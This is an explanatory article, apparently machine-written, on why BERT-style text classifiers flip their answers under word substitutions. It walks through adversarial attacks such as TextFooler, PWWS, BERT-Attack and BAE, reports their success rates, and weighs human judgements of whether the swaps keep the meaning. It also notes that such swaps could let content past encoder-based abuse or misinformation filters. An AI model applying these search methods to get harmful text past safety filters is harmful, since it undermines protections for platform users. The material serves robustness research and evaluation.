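# Why BERT and similar language models are brittle under word substitution

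## What BERT computes and what it means for it to be brittle

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is an encoder, which means it reads a whole text at once and outputs a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each piece of the text. These vectors are the model's representation of the text. A small classifier can learn to use them to sort texts by sentiment, topic, or nearly anything else with labelled examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that the model did better than any earlier system on eleven language tasks. Similar encoders soon followed, including RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

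About a year later, researchers began to call these models brittle. They found that replacing a few words of a text, apparently without changing its meaning, often makes a BERT classifier change its answer from correct to incorrect. Whether the criticism is fair depends partly on how the model processes a word and partly on which replacements count as harmless.

### One film review, step by step

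A BERT classifier trained on film reviews correctly labels this line from a review as negative: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed that replacing "film" with "films" changes the label to positive.

BERT works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, but the tokenizer splits rarer words. For example, it splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less", and marks the second piece to show that it continues a word. It also adds a classification token at the front and a separator at the end. If every word of the review stays whole, the input has thirteen tokens, including the full stop.

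Each token then receives an input vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. In the base version of BERT each of these has 768 numbers. If "film" and "films" are separate vocabulary entries, each has its own token vector, and the spelling they share plays no part in the calculation. So at this stage the swap replaces one vector out of thirteen and leaves the other twelve exactly as they were. (A swap to a rarer word that splits in two does more, since it pushes every later token along by one position.)

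That containment ends in the first of BERT's twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, and each head rebuilds the vector at position i as a weighted average over all positions j:

new vector at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √64)

Here q, k and v are three linear transformations of the incoming vectors, and the weights aᵢⱼ sum to one. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately before the next layer begins. Attention carries context between positions, so after a few layers the vector for "glass" can reflect that "philip" stands before it. Attention also spreads the effect of a word swap. The new word contributes a different v, and its different k changes how much weight other positions give it. Every vector can change as a result, including the one for the classification token, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that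 the change stays small.

The classifier uses only that last vector, C. It multiplies C by a matrix W with one row of 768 numbers per label and converts the results into probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ). With two labels, the answer is "positive" exactly when (w₊ − w₋) · C > 0, where w₊ and w₋ are the rows of W for the positive and negative labels. This condition defines a flat boundary through a 768-dimensional space, and replacing "film" with "films" moved C across it.

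### Where the labels come from

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages, and only the later one involves anybody's opinion of a film.

BERT was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. Its main pre-training task is masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words from the words around them. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. For example, "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is [MASK]" or, less often, "my dog is apple", and in both cases the target is "hairy". Pre-training therefore includes many word substitutions (random words replace 1.5% of all tokens), but it trains BERT to recover the original word, not to keep a judgement about the whole sentence steady when a word changes.

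A second pre-training task is to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Only this task trains C at this stage, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that C is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. It adds the matrix W, which has 1,536 parameters for two labels, and adjusts them together with the base model's 110 million. For the sentiment task in the original paper, the base model was fine-tuned for three passes over about 67,000 labelled phrases and reached 93.5% accuracy.

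So "BERT is brittle" is always shorthand for a claim about one copy of BERT, fine-tuned on one dataset. A flipped answer doesn't show whether pre-training or fine-tuning caused the error. Pre-training may have given "film" and "films" vectors that are further apart than their meanings warrant. Or fine-tuning may have based the decision boundary on whatever separated the labelled examples, including surface cues, which are properties of the wording that predict the label without determining it.

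### The tasks, and who still uses encoders for them

Most of the studies use one of three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative; "Great character interaction" is positive. In news topic classification, it assigns a story to a topic, such as business for a report about a central bank raising interest rates. The usual dataset is AG News, which has four topics. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts" entails the hypothesis "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters". The usual dataset is MNLI, which has 392,000 training pairs.

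Encoders are still commonly used for these jobs in 2026. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On short film-review phrases, BERT scored 94.4 on macro F1, an accuracy-like measure averaged over the labels. Claude scored the same with worked examples in its prompt, but cost roughly $600 per million requests against BERT's $8. The encoders scored clearly higher than the prompted models on news topics (94.6 against 91.4) and lower on long film reviews (94.8 against 96.5). Newer large models would probably do better than those two, but a roughly seventyfold difference in cost is a strong reason to use an encoder when a system labels millions of texts a day.

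The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends encoders for bounded supervised tasks, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that BERT is strong at classification. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) proposes compact encoders as an always-on first filter for unsafe content and personal data around larger language models. Someone trying to get past such a filter has a motive to look for a word that changes its output.

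Download counts also support this, though only loosely, because one automated pipeline can download a model's files thousands of times. Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, lists 95.3 million downloads for the original base BERT. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, topped the site's ranking in July 2026 with 255.4 million.

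### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is, loosely, an input that someone has altered so as to fool a model. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give the formal version. Let f be the classifier and s a text that it classifies correctly. A changed text s′ is an adversarial example if

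sim(s, s′) ≥ t and f(s) ≠ f(s′),

where sim is some measure of similarity and t is a threshold that the researcher picks.

This definition doesn't include the correct label of s′. It uses the similarity condition instead, on the assumption that if s′ is close enough to s, both have the same correct label, so a different answer from the model must be wrong.

This is reasonable for images, where the idea comes from, because shifting the brightness of every pixel by an amount no eye can detect leaves a picture that looks identical to a person and has the same label. Text has no equivalent, since the smallest possible edit replaces a character or a word, and a reader can see it. A small edit can also change the meaning a lot. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare: "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is one word away from the original line and means something else. They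 separate four conditions that a researcher might impose on s′: keeping the meaning, staying grammatical, overlapping with the original in its characters, and not looking tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but it would make any reader suspicious.

In practice, sim is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The vectors represent either the old and new word or the old and new text, in which case a separate sentence encoder produces them. There is no agreed threshold. Hauser and colleagues examined four attack algorithms, which are programs that search for swaps that change the model's answer. The minimum sentence similarity was 0.936 in one, 0.878 in another, and 0.2 in a third, while the fourth had no minimum.

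That choice matters a lot. The "film" to "films" swap came from an attack whose thresholds Morris and colleagues had tightened until they matched human judgements, and it is hard to see why a plural should change the classification of a review from negative to positive. But a looser attack on the same kind of classifier changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer went from positive to negative. A sensible reader's answer might change too, yet this still counts as a successful attack and an error by the classifier.

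A word swap is meaning-preserving if readers agree that the text still means the same thing, and label-preserving if the correct task answer stays the same. A swap can be one without the other, so even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough to tell whether the label is preserved. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label. In natural language inference, a swap can change the meaning and keep the label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which supports the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities" even if "great" becomes "bad".

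### Changing too easily, and not changing at all

The formal definition covers only one way to fail. A classifier is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when the correct answer has not changed, and over-stable if it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed or the input has become meaningless. Chen and colleagues give a pair of examples from a related task, deciding whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates. In both examples, the second question is "What's the main difference between digital and analog?"

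| First question | Correct answer | BERT's answer and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" | duplicate | duplicate, 92.2% |
| "digital" becomes "digitized" | duplicate | not duplicate, 92.3% |
| "difference" becomes "sameness" | not duplicate | duplicate, 97.6% |

One could quibble that a digitized system is not quite a digital one. The "sameness" edit is harder to dispute, and after it BERT gave its wrong answer a higher probability than it had given the right answer before the edit.

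On MNLI, Chen and colleagues searched for synonym swaps that would change BERT's answer and succeeded in 36.6% of attempts. When they swapped a single word for its antonym, the answer stayed the same in 57.5% of attempts. They assumed that synonyms keep the correct label and antonyms change it, but did not have people check each case. The weather example shows how the antonym assumption can fail, and one of their own synonym swaps turns "have continued to operate" into the ungrammatical "have incessant to operate". Both rates therefore probably overstate BERT's errors, and the gap between them is not a reliable measure of which fault is worse.

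This distinction is older than the work on BERT. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, argued that image classifiers are too sensitive, whereas question-answering systems are too stable, unable to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that shares words with it. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems for both problems, using edits that should not change the response ("bike" to "bicycle") and edits that should ("install" to "uninstall"). Over-stability persisted in larger models. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading language models on programming problems with damaged or altered wording. As long as the problem's familiar name remained, the models passed 85% of the time on average, even as the description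 disappeared. When a flipped word changed the task, they adapted in only 54% of cases.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of brittleness tend to slide between three statements: the classifier's answer changes, its representation changes, and the model does not understand the text.

That the answer changes is the easiest to establish. One runs the classifier on s and s′ and compares.

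Substituting a word nearly always changes the representation to some degree, because a different word has a different input vector. The answer flips only when C crosses the boundary. If C starts close to the boundary, a tiny movement can flip the answer, while a large movement parallel to the boundary leaves the answer unchanged. The size of the shift in the vectors therefore doesn't show by itself whether the model is brittle.

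Lack of understanding is an explanation, and it needs a good deal more. The swap has to be valid in the first place, and people have to cope with it better than the model does. That second condition is less trivial than it sounds. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) reports a comparison on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. When the experimenters altered the sentences, people lost accuracy too, on average by about as much as the models did. The difference lay in consistency, since the models switched their answers far more often. An unfamiliar word might also throw off a model that handles familiar ones perfectly well. (Some theorists hold that no model trained only on text can understand it, for want of grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. That argument does not depend on swaps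 at all.)

Robustness doesn't prove understanding either. Niu and Bansal tested a system in which two programs converse to find an entry that their databases share, and none of the ordinary edits hurt its performance. They then randomly replaced every word except the names of the database entries. The system was still robust, so they concluded that it had been ignoring everything else in the conversation.

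## Automated searches for word swaps that change BERT's answer

Much of the evidence that BERT is brittle comes from substitution attacks, which are programs that search for damaging word swaps. An attack needs a candidate set (the words it may use to replace a given word), a way of searching through the possible swaps, and constraints, which are conditions the changed text must meet. Most of these programs treat the classifier as a black box, sending it texts and using only the probabilities it returns.

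The best-known attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used against BERT and several older networks in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is still a standard test. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect altered texts, uses it as one of four attacks.

### TextFooler on one sentence

SNLI is a natural language inference dataset built from image captions. One example pairs the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" with the hypothesis "The child is at the beach." The correct answer is presumably neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball anywhere. TextFooler changes only the hypothesis.

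It first measures how much BERT's answer depends on each word. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y for a text X. The importance of a word w is the drop in that probability when TextFooler deletes w:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

TextFooler scores each word by deleting it and running BERT on the rest, so for the hypothesis "The child is at the beach", BERT classifies "The is at the beach", "The child is at the", and so on. If deleting a word w changes the answer to another label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in Z's probability, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X), to w's score. It then sorts the words by score and discards stop words, common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them usually ruins the grammar. That leaves "child" and "beach".

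TextFooler then looks for replacements for the highest-ranked word among counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "cheap" ends up near "expensive". Counter-fitting corrects this by using lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose these two values by trial, and they note that a lower threshold would give more varied candidates but preserve the meaning less well.

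A candidate must then have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. The sentence with the swap must also be similar enough to the sentence without it. The search measures this by the cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors from a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

BERT then classifies the sentence with each remaining candidate in place. If any candidate changes the answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next word, keeping the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability, if any does. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier choice.

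In the example, replacing one word didn't change BERT's answer, so TextFooler kept that replacement and went on to the other word. The resulting sentence, "The youngster is at the shore", did change the answer. Hypotheses in this dataset average eight words, and an attack on one takes about 60 queries. TextFooler uses only around nine of these on the original text and the deletions, and the rest on candidate replacements.

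Some attacks need only one swap. In another example, the premise describes two boys in blue soccer uniforms, and the hypothesis is "The boys are in band uniforms." Replacing "uniforms" with "garment" in the hypothesis was enough to change BERT's answer. The swap passed the part-of-speech filter because both words are nouns, although "in band garment" is ungrammatical.

### How the meaning can drift

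Jin and colleagues describe the sentence-similarity check in two ways. In their prose, it compares each changed text with the original, but in their pseudocode, it compares each changed text with the latest altered version, which already contains the swaps made so far.

The difference matters from the second swap onwards. If "youngster" went in first, the pseudocode would compare "The youngster is at the shore" with "The youngster is at the beach", and the original sentence would play no part in the check. A series of small steps, each acceptable, can then add up to a large one. In the worst case the angles between the vectors add, so with a threshold of ε the only floor on the similarity to the original after k swaps is

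cos(k · arccos ε), as long as the total angle is no more than 180°.

With ε = 0.9, similarity to the original could fall as low as 0.62 after two swaps and 0.22 after three. Swaps rarely all shift the text in the same direction, so the usual drift is smaller. Even so, the finished texts had an average similarity of only 0.65 for short film reviews and 0.45 for SNLI, although Jin and colleagues warn that the score is unreliable for texts of ten words or fewer.

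They also ran the attack without the check. BERT's accuracy under attack (the share of all test texts it still classified correctly after the attack) fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on the film reviews and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The check does remove some absurd words. For example, the attack changed "melrose place" in "like a south of the border melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the check and "melrose mise" without it. But the check blocks few successful attacks, which could mean either that BERT is brittle even to close synonyms or that the check is lenient. Later studies with human readers suggest that, for many of the swaps, the check is lenient.

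### BERT's accuracy under TextFooler

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The last column gives the average share of words that the attack replaced.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | inference | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MNLI | inference | 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
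| MR | sentiment, short film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | news topic | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Yelp | sentiment, business reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| IMDB | sentiment, long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Fake News | real or fake article | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

On SNLI, replacing 18.5% of eight words means one or two swaps, and the short film reviews took about three. These results fit the usual description of brittleness, in which a few words change the answer. The Fake News result does not fit this description, because the attack replaced about a hundred words per article. It was also easy to make BERT label a real article fake, but much harder to do the reverse.

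Older networks were also brittle. On the short film reviews, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8% and a recurrent network's from 80.7% to 3.1%, so BERT was somewhat more robust than either. On SNLI, BERT had no clear advantage over two earlier inference models, whose accuracy fell to 3.5% and 5.1%. None of these networks had BERT's pre-training, so masked language modelling can hardly be the whole cause of the brittleness, even if it contributes to it in BERT.

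### Random words instead of important ones

The most informative experiment in Jin and colleagues' paper is probably an ablation that removed the importance ranking. They chose the words to replace at random and kept the share of replaced words and the rest of the procedure the same.

| Dataset | Before the attack | Random words | Most important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
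| MR | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |

When the words to replace were chosen at random, BERT kept about four in five of its correct answers on the film reviews and about two in three on SNLI. Most of the drop in accuracy in the headline figures therefore depends on finding the right words to replace.

Even the middle column doesn't measure average brittleness, because only the positions were random. At each position, TextFooler still tried the available replacements on BERT and kept the most damaging one, which is not how writers choose synonyms. If the replacements were random too, BERT would presumably make even fewer errors, although some swaps would still be bad English or change the correct answer, as they do in the attack.

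An attack could succeed on most reviews even if 99% of the swaps it tried were harmless. Attacking a short film review takes 166 queries on average, of which about 145 test candidate swaps. Suppose that each candidate independently has a one in a hundred chance of changing BERT's answer. The chance that at least one of 145 succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁵, or 77%. TextFooler does better than random sampling because it starts with the important words and builds on partial successes.

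A successful search shows that BERT gives a different answer on at least one altered input and, if the swap is valid, that this answer is wrong. For someone running a spam or abuse filter, this may be all that matters, since an attacker needs only one such input. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* gives the example of a false post about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire at a Ukrainian power plant. A platform that blocks this post might let through a copy in which the dust is "coming". But a successful search doesn't show how often BERT would make such errors on unaltered text.

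The search also doesn't reveal why BERT changed its answer. The importance scores identify words on which the answer depends, but deleting "beach" leaves "The child is at the", which is not a sentence. The change in BERT's probabilities may therefore reflect the broken grammar as well as the loss of "beach". The search would look the same whether BERT changed its answer on the altered sentence because "youngster" was rarer in its training data, because it had learned to associate "beach" with a label, or for some other reason.

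Failed searches are also hard to interpret. With ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, there are 51¹⁰ possible versions of a text, about 10¹⁷. A greedy search tests at most 500 of them, so it can easily miss a combination that works. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) describes a more systematic problem, which earlier work had called an illusion of robustness. If a classifier gives nearly 100% probability to its answer whatever the text, deleting a word barely changes that probability, and the attack has no useful signal for choosing swaps. The classifier then looks robust because its confidence is badly calibrated. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst allowed swaps.

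### Other places to look for words, and other ways to search

TextFooler is one of several attacks of this kind. Alzantot and colleagues published an attack based on a genetic algorithm in 2018, before BERT existed. Ren and colleagues published PWWS in 2019, and BERT-Attack and BAE followed in 2020. These attacks differ in all three components.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Search | Main constraints |
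|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | neighbours in word-vector space | evolves a population of altered texts | a language model must find the new word plausible in context |
| PWWS | synonym dictionary | ranks words by importance and by the effect of their synonyms | the replacement must be a listed synonym |
| TextFooler | neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | ranks words by importance, then proceeds greedily | part of speech, word similarity, sentence similarity |
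| BERT-Attack | BERT's own masked-word predictions | ranks words by importance, then proceeds greedily | no stop words; no antonyms in sentiment tasks; sentence similarity |
| BAE | masked language model, which can also insert words | targets important words | grammar and fit with the context |

A genetic algorithm keeps many altered versions of a text at once. In each round it selects the versions that bring the classifier closest to an error, combines the swaps from two of them into a new version, and adds further random swaps. Unlike a greedy search, it can drop a swap that looked good at first. An attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an allowed change that makes the answer wrong. Jin and colleagues report that the original genetic attack had a success rate of 97.0% against a recurrent network on IMDB, where it changed 14.7% of the words, and 70.0%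 against a pre-BERT inference model on SNLI.

The genetic attack was less effective against BERT. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) compare it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the same tasks in *BERT-ATTACK*. On Yelp reviews, BERT kept 31.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, 6.6% under TextFooler and 5.1% under BERT-Attack. The genetic attack needed about 6,100 queries per review, TextFooler 743 and BERT-Attack 273. On SNLI hypotheses, the accuracies were 14.7%, 4.0% and 7.4%. The genetic attack's constraints may have already removed the words that would work, in which case a more thorough search would help little.

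PWWS ranks words by both their importance and how much the best available synonym for each would change the classifier's output, so an important word with no damaging synonym moves down the list. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran PWWS and TextFooler on BERT models with ordinary fine-tuning. On the short film reviews in MR, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 13.2% under PWWS and to 5.4% under TextFooler. On a dataset of sentences labelled subjective or objective, it fell from 97.4% to 42.0% and 25.3%, respectively. The dictionary PWWS uses seems to offer fewer damaging words than TextFooler's word vectors, though some of the extra words from the vectors are not real synonyms.

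BERT-Attack uses one copy of BERT to find words that change the answers of another. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then runs the original text through a pre-trained BERT that has not been fine-tuned and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. This requires only one pass for the whole text, which partly explains the attack's speed. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these words BERT-Attack combines likely pieces, scores how plausible each combination is, and keeps the best.

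The attack also replaces far fewer words than TextFooler. On the Fake News articles, it left BERT with 15.5% accuracy after changing 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article, while TextFooler changed about a hundred. Li and colleagues attribute the quality of their swaps to context, since BERT's predictions depend on the sentence. TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours without regard to the sentence, which is how it once turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". A less flattering explanation for the smaller number of changes is that the attack's candidates don't have to be synonyms.

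### Why a masked language model suggests antonyms

To predict a hidden word, BERT gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and pre-training penalises it by −log p(w), where w is the original word. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word fills that kind of gap. In "The acting was ___", both "good" and "bad" are common, so both should get a high probability. Their opposite meanings affect the penalty only when the rest of the sentence indicates which word fits, as in "The acting was ___ and I loved every minute".

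Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with "I like the cat." If BERT-Attack masked "cat", "dog" would fit just as well. They therefore leave the original word visible when they ask for predictions, which keeps the candidates closer to it. In sentiment tasks, they still have to remove antonyms with a dictionary, because the masked model "does not distinguish synonyms and antonyms". They describe this filter only for sentiment. In natural language inference, exchanging "cat" and "dog" can easily change the correct answer, and an antonym filter would miss it because the two words are not antonyms.

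BAE has the same weakness. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, show it attacking a film review that praises "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". BAE changed "powerful" to "short". The new phrase is fluent, and "short" is a perfectly ordinary thing to call a film, but most of the praise has gone. (It also changed "portray themselves" to "appear themselves", which is not fluent.)

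In Singh and colleagues' experiments, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews from 84.2% to 36.5% by changing 13.7% of the words. A2T, a faster attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, lowered it to 59.8%. Their own genetic attack lowered it to 19.5%, but changed 20.7% of the words. On AG News, BERT's accuracy was 81.6% under BAE and 73.2% under the genetic attack, whereas Jin and colleagues had lowered it to 12.5% with TextFooler.

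Differences this large make it hard to express BERT's robustness as a single number. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 58.2% under A2T and to 26.0% under TextFooler. Results also vary for the same attack. For TextFooler on the short film reviews, Jin and colleagues report 11.5% accuracy, Wang and colleagues 5.4%, and Wang and Lin 3.9%. The two later teams fine-tuned their own copies of BERT and used the version of TextFooler in TextAttack, a public library of attacks.

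### Whether the same swaps work on other models

An altered text that makes one model err is said to transfer if it also makes other models err. An attacker could prepare such texts using their own model and use them against one that allows no test queries. Transfer also offers a clue to why the models err.

Jin and colleagues collected altered texts that one model got wrong and tested the other models on them. Long film reviews altered to fool one model usually did not fool the others. On reviews altered to change BERT's answer, the convolutional network was still right 84.1% of the time and the recurrent network 85.1%, compared with about 89% to 90% on unaltered reviews. BERT was right on 90.2% of the reviews altered to fool the convolutional network and 87.9% of those altered to fool the recurrent network. Most of these swaps therefore worked because of something particular to one trained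 model.

On SNLI, by contrast, the two older inference models were right only 58.2% and 54.6% of the time on hypotheses altered to change BERT's answer, compared with 84% to 87% normally. The models may all have learned the same surface cues from the same training data, or the swaps may have changed the correct answer. If "kid" becomes "girl" in a hypothesis, the premise may no longer support it, and a good model that changed its answer would be scored as wrong against the old label. An invalid swap is more likely to matter in an eight-word sentence than in a 215-word review, so the higher transfer on SNLI isn't clear evidence of a shared fault.

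Jin and colleagues also state that texts altered to fool BERT, the most accurate model, are the best at fooling other models. Their figures support this in only one of the four possible comparisons. For example, reviews altered to fool the recurrent network lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 74.9%, further than those altered to fool BERT did.

### Newer encoders

BERT's successors were trained on more data with better methods, and some have more parameters. Wang and Lin used TextFooler to attack four encoders after ordinary fine-tuning, using the complete test sets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 improve on BERT, and BGE-M3 is a larger model that developers use mainly to produce vectors for search. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SciTail is an inference dataset. Each cell gives accuracy before and under attack.

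| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 91.5% → 6.6% | 85.6% → 3.9% | 84.4% → 2.3% | 92.8% → 44.5% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 93.8% → 7.8% | 88.7% → 6.8% | 87.0% → 6.1% | 93.6% → 42.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million | 95.2% → 8.6% | 90.7% → 9.9% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 95.5% → 47.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 93.4% → 6.6% | 87.2% → 5.2% | 87.0% → 4.8% | 94.5% → 45.0% |

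The newer models are more accurate on unaltered text, but hardly more robust. On SST-2, the four models' accuracies under attack differ by at most two percentage points, and BGE-M3, which has five times as many parameters as BERT, has the same accuracy as BERT, 6.6%.

Accuracy under attack depends much more on the dataset than on the model. BERT's is 2.3% on MRPC and 44.5% on SciTail. It was only 4.0% on SNLI in the original TextFooler experiments, although SNLI and SciTail are both inference tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy fell even less on two sets of commonsense multiple-choice questions, from 71.2% to 58.0% on one and from 59.9% to 48.2% on the other. The reason isn't obvious. The attack may have found fewer usable synonyms in these texts, or the fine-tuned models may have relied less on single words.

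*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT, an encoder released in December 2024, as a detector of AI-written text. Detection is a useful test case because a text is still AI-written after a program replaces some of its words with synonyms, so the correct label stays the same even when a swap is clumsy. The detector had already trained on attacked texts, which should have made it more robust, but its AUROC still fell from about 0.998 under simple character changes to 0.962 under synonym replacement. (AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random AI-written text than to a random human one.) Against a combination of several word-level attacks, it caught only 53% of AI-written texts at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A ModernBERT without this training would probably do worse.

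The weakness extends beyond encoders such as BERT. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a 2024 model that reads text left to right and can generate it, to classify the reviews in SST-2. TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 93.5% to 5.7%, and PWWS reduced it to 16.9%. The same attacks reduced their BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 6.3% and 13.8%, respectively. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* found that newer large models were often easier to attack than BERT in tests on misinformation and related tasks, with attacks on Google's Gemma up to 27% more successful.

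## Human judgements of whether the swaps keep the meaning

A changed answer is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. TextFooler uses a similarity score to judge this, but Jin and colleagues also had two native English speakers judge 100 altered sentences from each of two tasks. The SNLI sentences came from attacks on BERT, but the film reviews came from attacks on a recurrent network, so the reviews are only indirect evidence about the swaps that fool BERT.

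| Judgement | Film reviews (recurrent network) | SNLI (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the original text, 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered text, 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of original and altered text, 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). TextFooler does well on these figures, but later researchers asked people different questions about the same attack and got much worse results.

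### Asking about similarity and asking about meaning

Morris and colleagues objected to the word "similar" because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the one word that differs reverses the meaning. They showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, highlighted the changed characters, and asked whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Ten workers rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark.

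TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28 on the five-point scale, a little above "not sure". The genetic attack on a recurrent network averaged 2.70. On short film reviews alone, TextFooler scored 3.37, which is 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues had reported 0.91. The wording of the question probably explains much of that gap, though the judges and the attacked model also differed.

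When Hauser and colleagues first asked crowd workers whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning of a sentence, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" does. The workers seem to have judged whether both words fit the sentence, as they do in "Today was a ___ day". Hauser and colleagues then added a warning with this example, mixed test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" with the real ones, and rejected workers who gave strange answers about the test pairs.

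People also disagree about meaning. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer on a typical example. For *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged 150 examples from attacks on newer language models. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.63 on whether the meaning was the same and 0.79 on whether the model had hallucinated. A language model used as an automated judge agreed with each annotator about meaning roughly as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.68 and 0.64). A rating of 3.28 may therefore combine scores from readers who see no change and readers who see a large one.

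Morris and colleagues also tested two of their other conditions, that the altered text be grammatical and that it not look tampered with. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the checker found "a" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts, one of which calls a film "a grates, lanky flick". Workers asked to judge whether a short film review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

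### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual swaps instead of whole texts. They collected 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each in an eleven-word window with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each swap from 1 to 7, and it counted as valid if its average was at least 5, "somewhat agree". A separate set of word pairs, shown without context, received ten ratings each.

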